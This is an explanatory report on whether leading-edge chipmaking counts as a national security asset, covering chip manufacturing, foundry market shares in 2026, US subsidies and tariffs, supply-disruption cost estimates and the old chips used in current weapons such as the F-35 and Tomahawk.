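# Is leading-edge chipmaking a national security asset, and how do AI timelines change the answer?

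## What is leading-edge chipmaking, and who does it?

Leading-edge chipmaking is the mass production of computer chips on the newest manufacturing processes. As of late 2026, three companies do it: Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. Most of the output comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and the United States has spent heavily to get leading-edge factories built at home. It awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in direct funding for plants in Arizona (IBTimes UK, *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*, 2026). It also took a 10 percent stake in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in subsidies it had already promised (Jacobs, *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*).

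Officials justify the money by national security, but that justification is less obvious than it sounds, because most chips in today's weapons are old designs and new weapons take over a decade to field. In 1961 and 1962 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also styled the Department of War since 2025) and the space agency NASA bought every integrated circuit produced, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Commercial demand overtook theirs within about a decade. The most important customers now run data centres. High-performance computing, a category that includes processors for artificial intelligence (AI), made up 66 percent of TSMC's revenue, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Much of the security case therefore depends on how AI will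 affect military capability, and when.

### Chips, nodes and fabs

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The largest chips have many billions of transistors, which are microscopic switches. Logic chips compute and memory chips store data, and the argument over the leading edge is mostly about logic. Chipmakers work in factories called fabs, where they build chips on wafers, silicon discs usually 300 millimetres across, and then cut each wafer into individual chips. The yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, and it is usually low when a process is new.

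A node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and the number used to match the size of a feature on the chip. It now indicates only the order of the generations, not a physical size. Each company also picks its own names, so Intel's "18A" and TSMC's "2 nanometre" are rough equivalents at best.

"Leading-edge chip" here means a logic chip made on the newest one or two nodes in mass production, which in 2026 are roughly the 3 and 2 nanometre classes. A mature-node chip, which many writers call a "legacy chip", is made on an old, well-established node, usually 28 nanometres or larger. Many chips fall between these two groups, and companies choose their own cutoffs. TSMC counts everything from 7 nanometres down as "advanced", and those nodes brought in 77 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Its 3 and 2 nanometre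 nodes together made up 33 percent. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports that their share rose to 41 percent in the third quarter, though they accounted for a fairly small part of the wafers shipped.

### Why smaller transistors do more per watt

Each time a transistor switches, the circuit charges or discharges a tiny store of electricity. This takes roughly *CV*² of energy, where *C* is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor and its wiring hold per volt) and *V* is the voltage. Smaller transistors with shorter wires have less capacitance, so they use less energy. If the voltage can also fall, energy falls with its square, so 10 percent less voltage means about 19 percent less energy per switch. Designers can use the savings to make a chip run cooler or do more computing with the same electricity.

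For decades capacitance and voltage fell together. Then voltage stopped falling, because transistors that run at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, and heat became the limit. Intel had to abandon its Pentium 4 line, which depended on ever faster clock rates, around 2006 because of heat, according to American Affairs' *Solving America's Chip Manufacturing Crisis* (2025).

Progress since then has been steadier and smaller. TSMC expects its next full node, A14, to run 10 to 15 percent faster than its 2 nanometre node at the same power, or to use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. That power saving means 33 to 43 percent more computing per watt. These are a manufacturer's targets for a process due in volume in 2028, but they indicate the size of one step. One step is useful but not decisive, since someone with older chips can buy more of them and use more electricity.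 Three steps of that size would give 2.4 to 2.9 times as much computing per watt, and making up that gap with older chips gets expensive.

### From design to finished AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models in a data centre. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers using enormous amounts of data, and inference is running the trained model. Nvidia sells the best-known AI chips but owns no fabs. It designs the chips and hires a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips. Designers work from a kit of rules and parts that the foundry supplies for one node, so moving a finished design to another foundry means redoing much of the work.

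The next step is patterning, in which a machine shines light through or off a mask to print the circuit's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres. Leading-edge fabs use extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, for the finest layers. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine lines by exposing one layer several times with the older light, but this adds steps and more chances to spoil the wafer.

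Patterning is one stage in a longer cycle. After each exposure, the fab etches away material, lays down new films, implants atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and polishes the surface flat for the next layer. A leading-edge wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times over several months, and one badly aligned layer can ruin everything beneath it.

The processors on the wafer must be packaged to become AI chips. A packaging plant cuts them out and mounts each one beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each stack is a pile of memory chips, joined to the processor by thousands of very short connections. AI models move so much data that a processor with ordinary memory would be idle much of the time. The memory comes from different fabs than the processors, and mostly from different companies. Its main makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

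An AI chip called "American-made" may still depend on Taiwan for packaging. Jacobs reports that when TSMC's Arizona fab finished its first AI chip wafer for Nvidia, the wafer had to be sent to Taiwan to be packaged. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026, according to People News' *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度*. Counting only where wafers are made therefore overstates how much of the supply chain the United States has.

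### Why so few firms are left

A high-volume fab at the newest node costs $20–30 billion, by American Affairs' estimate, and the owner has to spread that cost over as many wafers as possible. When an EUV machine stops for repair or maintenance, a fab with four loses a quarter of its capacity, while a fab with forty loses a fortieth. The small fab must either keep a costly spare or accept the lost output. Engineers at large fabs also learn faster, since they find and fix faults by processing wafers.

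TSMC classifies its plants by how many wafers they start each month: about 10,000 for a "mini-fab", about 25,000 for a "mega-fab" and more than 100,000 for a "giga-fab". It describes operating costs as high for mini-fabs and low for giga-fabs. As of 2025 it ran four giga-fabs, all in Taiwan. They make a mix of nodes from 130 nanometres down to 3, so the 100,000 figure covers all of a site's production, much of which is not leading-edge.

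Few companies can fill a plant like that with their own products. American Affairs estimates that a 100,000-wafer fab could make about 262 million computer processors a year, while Intel sold perhaps 190 to 230 million in 2023. Even Intel, the world's biggest maker of such processors, could not have kept one fully efficient fab busy. Other chipmakers had seen the problem earlier. AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, gave up its factories in 2008, and they became the foundry GlobalFoundries. IBM handed over its chip plants to the same company in 2015, and GlobalFoundries itself stopped advancing at 12 nanometres. A foundry can fill its fabs by pooling orders from many designers. TSMC also benefits from designing no chips of its own, whereas a company that hires Intel has to show its plans to a competitor.

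Scale is only part of the explanation. The same article also blames a series of Intel management decisions, including its refusal to make a chip for the first iPhone, and attributes part of TSMC's profitability to Taiwanese government subsidies. But scale explains why the field is so hard to re-enter. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, 70 to 80 percent of it on advanced processes, and says a new node now takes five to seven years to develop, equip and bring to high volume.

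### Who makes what at the end of 2026

The last column below shows foundries' market shares by revenue for the second quarter of 2026. The figures come from the research firm TrendForce, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) and Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). SMIC is China's largest foundry.

| Company | Newest node in production | Where it makes that node | Share of foundry revenue, Q2 2026 |
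|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | 2 nm | Taiwan | 72.5% |
| Samsung | 2 nm | South Korea | 5.9% |
| Intel | 18A (2 nm class) | Arizona and Oregon | not ranked |
| SMIC | N+3 (7 nm class) | China | 5.4% |

The 72.5 percent in the last column is TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue, not Taiwan's share or a share of leading-edge chips. TrendForce credits revenue to the company, wherever its fabs are, and includes every node, old and new. SMIC nearly matches Samsung on this measure even though its technology is about three generations behind. Intel is missing because it mostly makes its own products. Intel (2026) reported $6.7 billion of foundry revenue for the third quarter, against $6.3 billion of sales between its own divisions.

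All of TSMC's leading-edge output will come from Taiwan until its second Arizona plant starts 3 nanometre production, which should happen in the third quarter of 2027. People News describes this as TSMC's first 3 nanometre production outside Taiwan. TSMC's first Arizona plant has made chips on the N4 process since late 2024, but N4 belongs to the 5 nanometre family, so it falls just outside the leading edge as defined here. Some AI chips, including those on Nvidia's Arizona wafer, are made on nodes slightly behind the newest.

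The United States now mass-produces some of the most advanced chips, though in early 2025 American Affairs could still write that it made none. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports that Intel makes 18A chips at its Fab 52 in Arizona and at its development site in Oregon. Intel's chief executive put the yield at 70 percent in November 2026. The main products so far are Intel's own processors for laptops and servers. These are not AI chips in the sense above, though AI data centres also need server processors.

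Samsung brought a 2 nanometre phone chip to market in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), and plans to make chips on the same node in Texas from 2027.

SMIC has no EUV machines because US sanctions keep it from buying them. Sources disagree about how advanced its best process is without them. The Turkish daily Yeni Akit, in *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung'un ardından üçüncü sırada* (2026), calls SMIC's best process 5 nanometre class. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, calls it 7 nanometre class based on a teardown of an actual chip, which is better evidence. The teardown showed denser circuits than before and a significant gap in efficiency. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC's limited output as a more immediate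 constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

The widely quoted claim that Taiwan makes "over 90 percent" of the most advanced chips often comes with no year and no definition of "most advanced". Jacobs's version, "nearly all", has neither. TrendForce (2026) cites analysts who put TSMC's 3 nanometre output at 150,000 wafers a month in the first half of 2026. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, relays a figure of up to 15,000 wafers a month for 18A "at both sites", which could be a total or a number for each. Counting only these two companies, Taiwan's share in mid-2026 was roughly 91 percent if Intel's figure is a total and 83 percent if it is for each site. Including TSMC's 2 nanometre wafers, still few at that point, would raise the share, while including Samsung's wafers and Intel's slightly older lines would lower it. "Over 90 percent"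 is therefore believable for 2026 but unproven, and the American share is small but no longer zero.

American Affairs puts the share of the world chip market held by fabs in the United States at 12 percent in early 2025. Jacobs expects them to make about 10 percent of world output in 2030, even after US capacity grows by half. Both figures include memory and mature-node chips, so neither measures the US share of leading-edge production.

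### Timelines, and the exact question

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. AI that writes most software and AI that outperforms people at every desk job could arrive many years apart, so two forecasters who seem to disagree about dates may have different levels in mind.

The military effect date is the date when AI changes what armed forces can do in practice, which comes later than the laboratory demonstration. Suppose that in 2028 a model can plan an air campaign better than a human staff can. If the air force then needs five years to test it, connect it to its networks and retrain its officers, the military effect date is 2033. The delay might be much shorter for other uses.

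Lead time is the time from a decision to its first useful result, such as a working fab or a fielded weapon. The catch-up date is when a rival can make comparable chips in comparable numbers. A government may care less about owning fabs than about assured access, meaning confidence that it can still get chips in a crisis, wherever they come from.

Whether leading-edge chipmaking is a national security asset depends on what it is for, what the alternatives are, and when it is needed. Guidance chips for missiles and computing power for AI are different purposes, and a fab that serves one may do nothing for the other. The $20–30 billion for a fab could instead buy a stockpile of chips, data centres or the weapons themselves. A fab that reaches full output in 2032 would come too late for a war that AI decides in 2029, but it could matter a great deal if the military effect date is 2036 and no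 rival has caught up.

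## Why is leading-edge chipmaking called a national security asset?

People who call leading-edge chipmaking a national security asset usually make four claims, often all at once:

- Weapons: better chips make better weapons.
- Supply: a cut in supply would cripple the economy and the arms industry.
- AI: AI will decide which countries are powerful, and AI needs these chips.
- Leverage: a country that controls the supply can put pressure on countries that need it.

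*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, President Trump's January 2026 proclamation that put a tariff on some advanced chips, discusses missile guidance, pacemakers and AI data centres within four paragraphs. But the claims about these uses rest on different evidence and justify different purchases.

### Better chips make better weapons

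The weapons claim has the longest history. In the 1950s, military electronics kept breaking down. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in the chip industry, cites a 1952 study in which 60 percent of the US Navy's electronic equipment worked badly because of faulty vacuum tubes. Transistors were more reliable, but a complex weapon needed thousands of separate parts, and every joint between them could fail. The integrated circuit, which Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments first demonstrated in 1958, put many parts on one piece of material. *The Integrated Circuit and the Future of AI Leadership* (Kreps, 2026) reports that Texas Instruments then used Air Force money to demonstrate the difference by building two equivalent computers, one with 9,000 separate components and the other with 587 integrated circuits.

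Private buyers were slow to adopt integrated circuits. IBM, then the chip industry's largest private customer, decided against using them in its new 360 computers. Two government decisions created the market instead. In 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and soon afterwards the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. By Slomovic's figures, the federal share of US integrated circuit sales fell from 100 percent in 1962 to 72 percent in 1965 and 37 percent in 1968. These figures include smaller buyers such as the CIA, and those before 1965 are estimates. The federal share fell because the whole market grew from $4 million to $312 million over those six years, while government purchases rose from $4 million to $115 million.

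Large orders at high prices encouraged companies to enter the business and let them learn to make chips cheaply. Robert Noyce, the integrated circuit's other inventor, estimated that an initial $2 million of government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies (Noyce, in *Integrated circuits in military equipment*). But the military contributed more as a customer than as a source of inventions. A 1977 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, quoted by Slomovic, found almost no major semiconductor innovation that came directly from a defence-sponsored project. American Affairs' *How Intel's Innovation Problem Became a National Security Crisis* gives the military more credit, especially for manufacturing equipment. Research on optics for spy satellites led to a 1973 machine for printing chip patterns, an ancestor of today's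 EUV tools.

By the late 1970s the Pentagon was a minor customer, but it had a new reason to want good electronics. William Perry, the Pentagon's top weapons development official from 1977, recalled in *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997) that the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as the United States. He and Defense Secretary Harold Brown saw no way to match those numbers, so they set out to compensate with technology. Their "offset strategy" combined reconnaissance systems to find targets, guided weapons to hit them, and stealth aircraft to get the weapons past air defences.

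### What the 1991 Gulf War showed

NATO never fought the Soviet army, so these weapons had their first big test against Iraq in 1991, in Operation Desert Storm. *Defense Aerospace and the New World Order* (Perry, 1993) reports that F-117 stealth aircraft dropped 2,100 laser-guided bombs, and 1,700 landed within ten feet of the aim point. US and allied aircraft flew about 3,000 sorties a day and lost about one aircraft a day. At the 1 to 2 percent loss rate that Perry considered normal against such dense air defences, they would have lost 30 to 60 a day.

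Perry was judging his own programme, but the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, argued that unguided bombs had mattered more, since the air forces dropped far more of them and each cost less. Perry replied that the right measure is targets destroyed, not bombs dropped. His argument was stronger, but some early claims about high-tech weapons did not hold up. The Army first put the success rate of its Patriot missile against Iraqi Scud missiles at 96 percent, and the Pentagon later said only that "the majority" of engagements had succeeded, according to POGO's *High Tech Weapons In Desert Storm*, a paper from a watchdog group. In one engagement a Patriot computer failed and 28 people died.

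Iraq was also the wrong opponent to test the offset strategy against. CNA's *Wrong War Right Weapons* (2021) notes that the Pentagon had developed the weapons for an enemy and a battlefield nothing like those in the Gulf. Iraqi forces had mostly Soviet equipment, but by Perry's account they were about equal in number to the forces they faced. The war therefore showed that better technology could beat a force of equal size quickly and with few losses, but not whether it could make up for being outnumbered three to one.

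Most of the chips in these weapons were not the newest available. Perry wrote that the Pentagon developed the systems in the 1970s and fielded them in the 1980s. The Patriot's main computer had a 1970s design with limited ability to do high-precision calculations, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Software Problem*. The laser-guided bombs needed even less computing power. TIME's *The Weapons* describes a simple laser detector on the nose, linked to movable fins in the tail. The Tomahawk cruise missile needed more, because it compared the ground below with stored maps and the view ahead with stored pictures.

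In 1979 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme because its weapons were falling behind commercial electronics. By 1988 the programme had cost nearly $1 billion, and Slomovic found only one system, the F-111D jet, that was getting the new chips. Contractors blamed weapons managers who would not risk untried technology, and the chips were still expensive. This evidence gives dates for designs and programmes, not individual chips, but all of it suggests that weapons lagged behind commercial electronics.

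So the Gulf War supports a weaker version of the weapons claim. The US-led coalition used electronics that were often a decade old or more, in a system whose parts worked well together, and beat an opponent that had nothing comparable. A national lead in chipmaking probably helped, but the relevant lead was the one the United States had held in the 1970s.

### A cut in supply would cripple the economy

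The supply claim concerns chips that the world already uses. Bloomberg Economics modelled the effects of losing Taiwan's chips, in a report that Insurance Journal (2026) republished. It estimated that a war over Taiwan between the United States and China would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6 percent of world output, and that a year-long Chinese blockade of the island would cost 5.3 percent.

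The economists first estimated that losing Taiwan would remove 62 percent of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31 percent of less advanced ones. The 62 percent figure is based on 2024 capacity and probably covers more than the two newest nodes, where Taiwan's share is higher. They then assumed that any industry that uses chips would cut output in proportion to its loss of chips, so a phone maker with 60 percent fewer chips would make 60 percent fewer phones. They used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to trace the damage to other industries, such as the metal producers that supply carmakers. They also modelled trade barriers between China and the US side and, in the war scenario, closed ports. Where an industry suffered from both a chip shortage and lost trade, they counted only the larger loss. Finally, they added a financial panic, which in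 the war scenario was about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

The blockade figure is the better guide to the chips' value, because the war figure includes a complete end to US-China trade. Industries that directly use chips produce 5.3 percent of world output, coincidentally the same percentage as the estimated loss from a blockade. Cutting their output by 30 to 60 percent would directly reduce world output by 1.6 to 3.2 percent. The rest of the blockade loss comes from knock-on effects, tariffs and falling markets.

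The weakest step is the assumption that output falls in proportion to chip supply. The loss would be smaller if manufacturers used up stocks, redesigned products or saved scarce chips for their most valuable goods, but one missing chip can also hold up a whole car. The Columbian's *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan* carried an earlier version of the estimate, from January 2024, in which the loss from a war rose from 10.2 to 14 percent of world output if all production that used chips stopped. The loss also depends on how long the crisis lasts. The economists modelled a full year for simplicity, though they thought a few months of war plausible and expected a blockade to end much sooner than a year.

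Other estimates vary widely. The Institute for Economics and Peace, a think tank, puts the cost of a war at $10 trillion and that of a blockade at $2.7 trillion, according to Vision of Humanity. Bloomberg's estimate for a blockade is 5.3 percent, or about $5.9 trillion. The two groups nearly agree about a war but differ by a factor of two about a blockade, the scenario that depends mostly on chips. For the United States alone, Jacobs cites an 11 percent fall in output from a 2022 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a lobby group whose members stood to gain from subsidies. Bloomberg's figure is 6.6 percent, even for a war. Walters, in *Losing Taiwan Semiconductor Would Devastate US Economy*, gives $1.6 trillion, or about 8 percent of US output, but this figure measures how much output a disruption could affect rather than how much it would destroy.

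Even the low estimates are large enough to justify spending something on protection. Bloomberg considers both a war and a full blockade unlikely for now, but a 1 percent annual chance of a year-long blockade would mean an expected loss of about $59 billion a year on Bloomberg's figures and $27 billion on the institute's. By comparison, Congress set aside a total of $39 billion for chip factories in 2022. New American fabs would prevent only part of the expected loss, so this doesn't show that the subsidies were worth the money, only that a low probability isn't enough reason to dismiss them.

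Much of the loss would come from a shortage of older chips, which leading-edge fabs don't make. Kreps points out that shortages of ordinary microcontrollers during the COVID-19 pandemic stopped production of cars, industrial machinery and even some defence systems. The best argument for prioritising leading-edge chips is that they are harder to replace. Many countries make older chips and could expand production. If Taiwan's newest fabs went offline, only Samsung and Intel could make anything similar, and they make far less.

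### AI will decide future power, and it needs these chips

The claim about AI is a forecast. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, recommended in its 2021 final report that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. American Affairs makes the strongest version of the argument, that AI, autonomous drones and other new technologies will decide future wars, and that countries with early and assured access to the best chips will dominate them.

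The National Academies made this argument in more detail in their 2024 report to Congress. Military AI needs advanced chips both in data centres, which use very large numbers of them, and in drones and guided munitions. Each drone or munition needs only a few chips but has little power to spare, so each chip has to do a lot of computing with very little energy. The committee wanted the Pentagon to become a "fast follower" that lets commercial companies develop each new generation of chips and is then the first military in the world to field it.

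As of 2024, the Pentagon's rules kept it from using most leading-edge chips because foreign-owned companies made them abroad. The National Academies concluded that while foreign companies lead, the Pentagon must choose between the most advanced chips and chips from a fully trusted source. A leading-edge fab in the United States run by an American company would remove the need to choose, which is a more specific argument for having one than the general importance of AI.

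The AI claim needs evidence that AI will change the balance of military power, and that older chips, in larger numbers and with more electricity, could not do the same job. The committee's view that whoever controls AI's supply chain will have a significant advantage in future wars is an expert judgement, not a measurement, and it is hard to act on without a date.

### Control of supply gives leverage

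If only a few companies can make something, they or their governments can refuse to sell it. The United States already uses export controls to limit China's access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Companies also use this power on a smaller scale. In 2021 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said publicly that Taiwan was not stable. According to American Affairs, TSMC responded by cancelling a 40 percent discount on the chips it made for Intel. Intel was in a poor position to object, since it came to rely on outside suppliers such as TSMC for about 30 percent of its wafers, including most of its advanced designs.

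Leverage doesn't always favour the United States. Many Taiwanese think of their chip industry as a "silicon shield", because countries that need the chips have a reason to protect the island. Lowy Institute's *Taiwan's Two-Speed AI Economy* says TSMC is well aware that its government fears losing that shield. Every leading-edge fab that moves to Arizona makes the United States safer from a cut-off and gives it slightly less reason to defend Taiwan. China also has leverage through older chips. Bloomberg's war scenario assumes that China stops exporting chips, which would remove 32 percent of the world's capacity for older chips.

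### How the claims became policy

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 was the largest recent US commitment to chipmaking. It provided $52.7 billion for chips, including about $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies and $13 billion for research and training (Blessing, 2025, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025*). The law also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories and equipment.

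The official rationale was mostly the supply claim. NIST's *National Security*, a page from the agency that runs the programme, starts from the pandemic shortage, when the United States made none of the most advanced chips and too few legacy chips. The other claims affected the details of the act. In 2024 the Pentagon awarded Intel $3 billion from the act for a "Secure Enclave" programme, to meet the department's need for state-of-the-art chips. The act also has a leverage clause, which mostly bars companies that take the money from new chip manufacturing in "countries of concern", including China, for ten years. The government can take back the whole award if they break the rules.

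In 2025 the government went further and took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel. It wanted to keep at least one American company at the leading edge in case the United States lost access to Taiwan. A year earlier, the National Academies had warned that "national champions" with no competitors have a poor record in high technology, and had recommended several competing foundries in the United States and allied countries. The government also subsidises TSMC, so it has not made Intel its only supplier, but its stake gives it a financial reason to favour Intel over competitors.

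The 2026 tariffs rest on Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. In its tariff proclamation, the White House reported that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10 percent of those it needs. It also listed radar, missile guidance and sixteen critical infrastructure sectors as dependent on chips. According to Mondaq's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, the findings of the Commerce Department's investigation were not public, so outsiders could not check the analysis behind the published conclusions.

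The tariff is narrow. Since 15 January 2026 it has added 25 percent to the price of certain advanced computing chips, but not if the buyer will use them in US data centres, research, start-ups or government. These exemptions cover most of the chips that American AI companies buy, even though officials declared imported AI chips a threat to national security. The government probably put having AI chips soon ahead of making them at home because a tax on those chips would slow down AI in the United States now, while the domestic fabs it encouraged would take years to build.

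That decision may not last. The Commerce Department was due to review the market for data-centre chips by 1 July but had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). In September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans for a broad chip tariff that would exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States (*Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*, McLoone, 2026). He has threatened rates of up to 100 percent on Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers that don't invest there, according to *What U.S.' tariff push means for Korea's semiconductor industry* (The Korea Times, 2026). The tariff threat is also leverage, but it comes from the size of the American market rather than from control of chips.

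### Can "strategic industry" justify any subsidy?

Supporters of free markets can object that this reasoning lets governments justify protecting almost any industry. If an industry is strategic whenever the armed forces depend on it and the country imports a lot of what it makes, then steel, boots and food could also qualify, since armies need them too. Section 232 makes such protection easier to justify because it requires officials to consider the close relation between economic welfare and national security.

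Recent events support the objection. In October 2026 President Trump made the same finding about robots and industrial machinery, on similar grounds: nearly all modern defence systems depend on these machines, and the United States makes fewer than it uses (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery*, 2026). Protection can also backfire. Mihalick (2026), in *Broad Tariffs on Semiconductors Risk Economic Harm and American Security*, argues that broad chip tariffs would backfire and favours targeted measures. In the 1980s the United States restricted imports of Japanese memory chips, which helped new producers in Korea and Taiwan enter the market, while most American producers eventually left it. American Affairs, which recounts this, still considers the wider policy of the time largely successful because US chip manufacturing recovered.

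The best reply is to use a stricter test. In 2006 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, divided chips into three groups: those that give no strategic advantage, commercial leading-edge chips that are vital to how well military equipment performs, and chips made only for the military. The National Academies argue that only the last two bear on the Pentagon's technological lead. The test could also include the number of suppliers, the time needed to replace them, and whether private buyers have enough reason to prepare for a cut-off themselves.

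The answers to these questions support treating leading-edge chips as a national security asset. Unlike boots, they have few suppliers, and a new factory costs $20–30 billion. Jacobs reports that major American technology companies mostly left their supply chains unchanged despite years of official warnings about Taiwan. That may have been rational for each company, since it would bear its own losses in a blockade but not everyone else's. The board's forecast is another reason not to rely on the market. In 2006, the board expected US chip manufacturing to remain strong enough for defence needs for another 10 to 20 years. By 2022, the United States had none of the world's capacity below 10 nanometres.

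This reply shows that leading-edge chips differ from most other industries, but it does not say how much a government should spend on them.

### Which claims depend on an AI timeline?

The supply claim barely depends on AI timelines. A blockade next year would stop phone and car factories even if AI never improved again. AI already raises the economic cost of a blockade, because so much investment and so much of the stock market depend on AI. The weapons claim doesn't depend on AI timelines for radar, guidance and communications, but it does for weapons that carry their own AI, because nobody knows when such weapons will be good enough to change how wars go.

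The AI claim depends entirely on when AI becomes militarily important. A new fab could open too late if that happens soon, and rivals could catch up in chipmaking first if it takes longer. The leverage claim depends only partly on that timing. A supplier can threaten to cut off its customers today because they want chips today. But withholding chips to hold back a rival's military AI works only if that AI becomes important before the rival can make good enough chips itself.

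## Which chips do weapons use today?

Today's weapons mostly use old chips. American Affairs reports that 11 percent of the Pentagon's chip spending goes to chips under 28 nanometres, 18 percent to chips between 28 and 90, and 66 percent to chips between 90 and 350. It also puts the Pentagon's share of the world chip market at less than 1 percent. If these figures are right, a fab that makes 2 nanometre chips contributes almost nothing to the weapons now in service.

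### What the spending figures measure

The breakdown does not come from the Pentagon's accounts. Its source is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023), a Commerce Department survey of companies that sell chips. In October 2022 the bureau sent a compulsory questionnaire to about 200 organisations that design, make or distribute chips in the United States. It had 194 responses by May 2023. Companies reported which uses their revenue came from and which node they mainly worked with, and the bureau combined the answers:

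| End use | Under 28 nm | 28 to 90 nm | 90 to 350 nm | 350 nm and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence | 11% | 18% | 66% | 6% |
| Foreign defence | 5% | 17% | 71% | 7% |
| Cars | 17% | 22% | 51% | 9% |
| Mobile devices | 73% | 8% | 11% | 8% |
| Servers | 92% | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| All uses | 66% | 8% | 20% | 6% |

The top row therefore shows chip companies' revenue from sales they classed as US defence, which would include sales to weapons contractors. The bureau gives no year for the split, but its matching estimate of market size is for 2022.

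The method is rough. The bureau warns that a company's main node may not represent everything it sells, and one that mainly sells 130 nanometre chips may also sell newer ones. Companies also decided for themselves what counted as defence. They probably recorded the processor in a Pentagon data centre as a server chip, since they had little reason to track who bought the server. So the table is a better guide to weapons and other military equipment than to all the computing the Pentagon uses.

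The 11 percent figure also includes chips that weren't leading-edge. "Under 28 nanometres" covers about a decade of nodes, from 22 nanometres down to the 5 nanometre class that was the leading edge for most of 2022. The leading-edge share was probably well below 11 percent, but the survey can't show how far below.

The "less than 1 percent" figure is less reliable. The bureau's own estimate is $13 billion of US defence sales in a $660 billion market, or 2 percent. The lower figure has circulated for years. *Semiconductor Industrial Base Focus Study* (Radack, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), a report from the Institute for Defense Analyses, put the Pentagon's share of the market at just under 1 percent when the market was half that size. The studies may measure different things, but the Pentagon is a small customer on either figure.

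US defence makes up a larger share of the market for older chips. The bureau's percentages and dollar estimates imply that it accounts for roughly 0.3 percent of world revenue from chips under 28 nanometres and 6.5 percent of revenue from chips between 90 and 350 nanometres. Losing the Pentagon's business would barely affect TSMC, but it might matter to the owner of an old fab.

### The chips in three kinds of weapon

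The F-35 fighter is the usual example of a modern weapon that depends on Taiwan. It uses hundreds of chips, and TSMC and its smaller Taiwanese competitor UMC are among the main foundries that make them, according to Bean and Kuehn's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge*. Some are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), grids of logic blocks whose connections the buyer sets after the chip leaves the factory. A weapons maker can buy a standard FPGA and program it as a signal processor instead of paying for a custom chip design. According to the Atlantic Council's *To secure reprogrammable chips, the US must address supply chain risks*, FPGAs are also vital to the Javelin anti-tank missile, and the same kind of chip goes into Volvo cars and Microsoft's data centres.

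The American company Xilinx invented the FPGA and supplies parts for the F-35, according to HotHardware's *TSMC Under U.S. Pressure As Chip Supplier For Lockheed F-35 Lightning II*. Xilinx designed its chips, but as of 2021 the Taiwanese companies TSMC and UMC made most of its wafers, and TSMC was the main source for its advanced products, according to The Diplomat's *How Taiwan Underwrites the US Defense Industrial Complex* (2021).

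The F-35's dependence on Taiwan is good evidence that a war over the island could interrupt the supply of parts for American aircraft, but weak evidence that those aircraft need leading-edge chips of 2 or 3 nanometres. Bean and Kuehn don't say which nodes the F-35's chips are made on. UMC's role suggests that many are made on older nodes, since the Bureau of Industry and Security found that UMC relies mostly on nodes above 40 nanometres.

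The Tomahawk cruise missile is at the other extreme. Bean and Kuehn write that many chips in today's weapons are older than those in an 8-bit Nintendo console, which went on sale in the 1980s, and they give the Tomahawk and the F-16 fighter as examples of systems that still use such chips. They don't identify a particular chip, and the Navy has upgraded the Tomahawk several times, so their account doesn't show that every part of the current version is that old. It does fit the missile's history, since the Tomahawk was already in service in the 1991 Gulf War.

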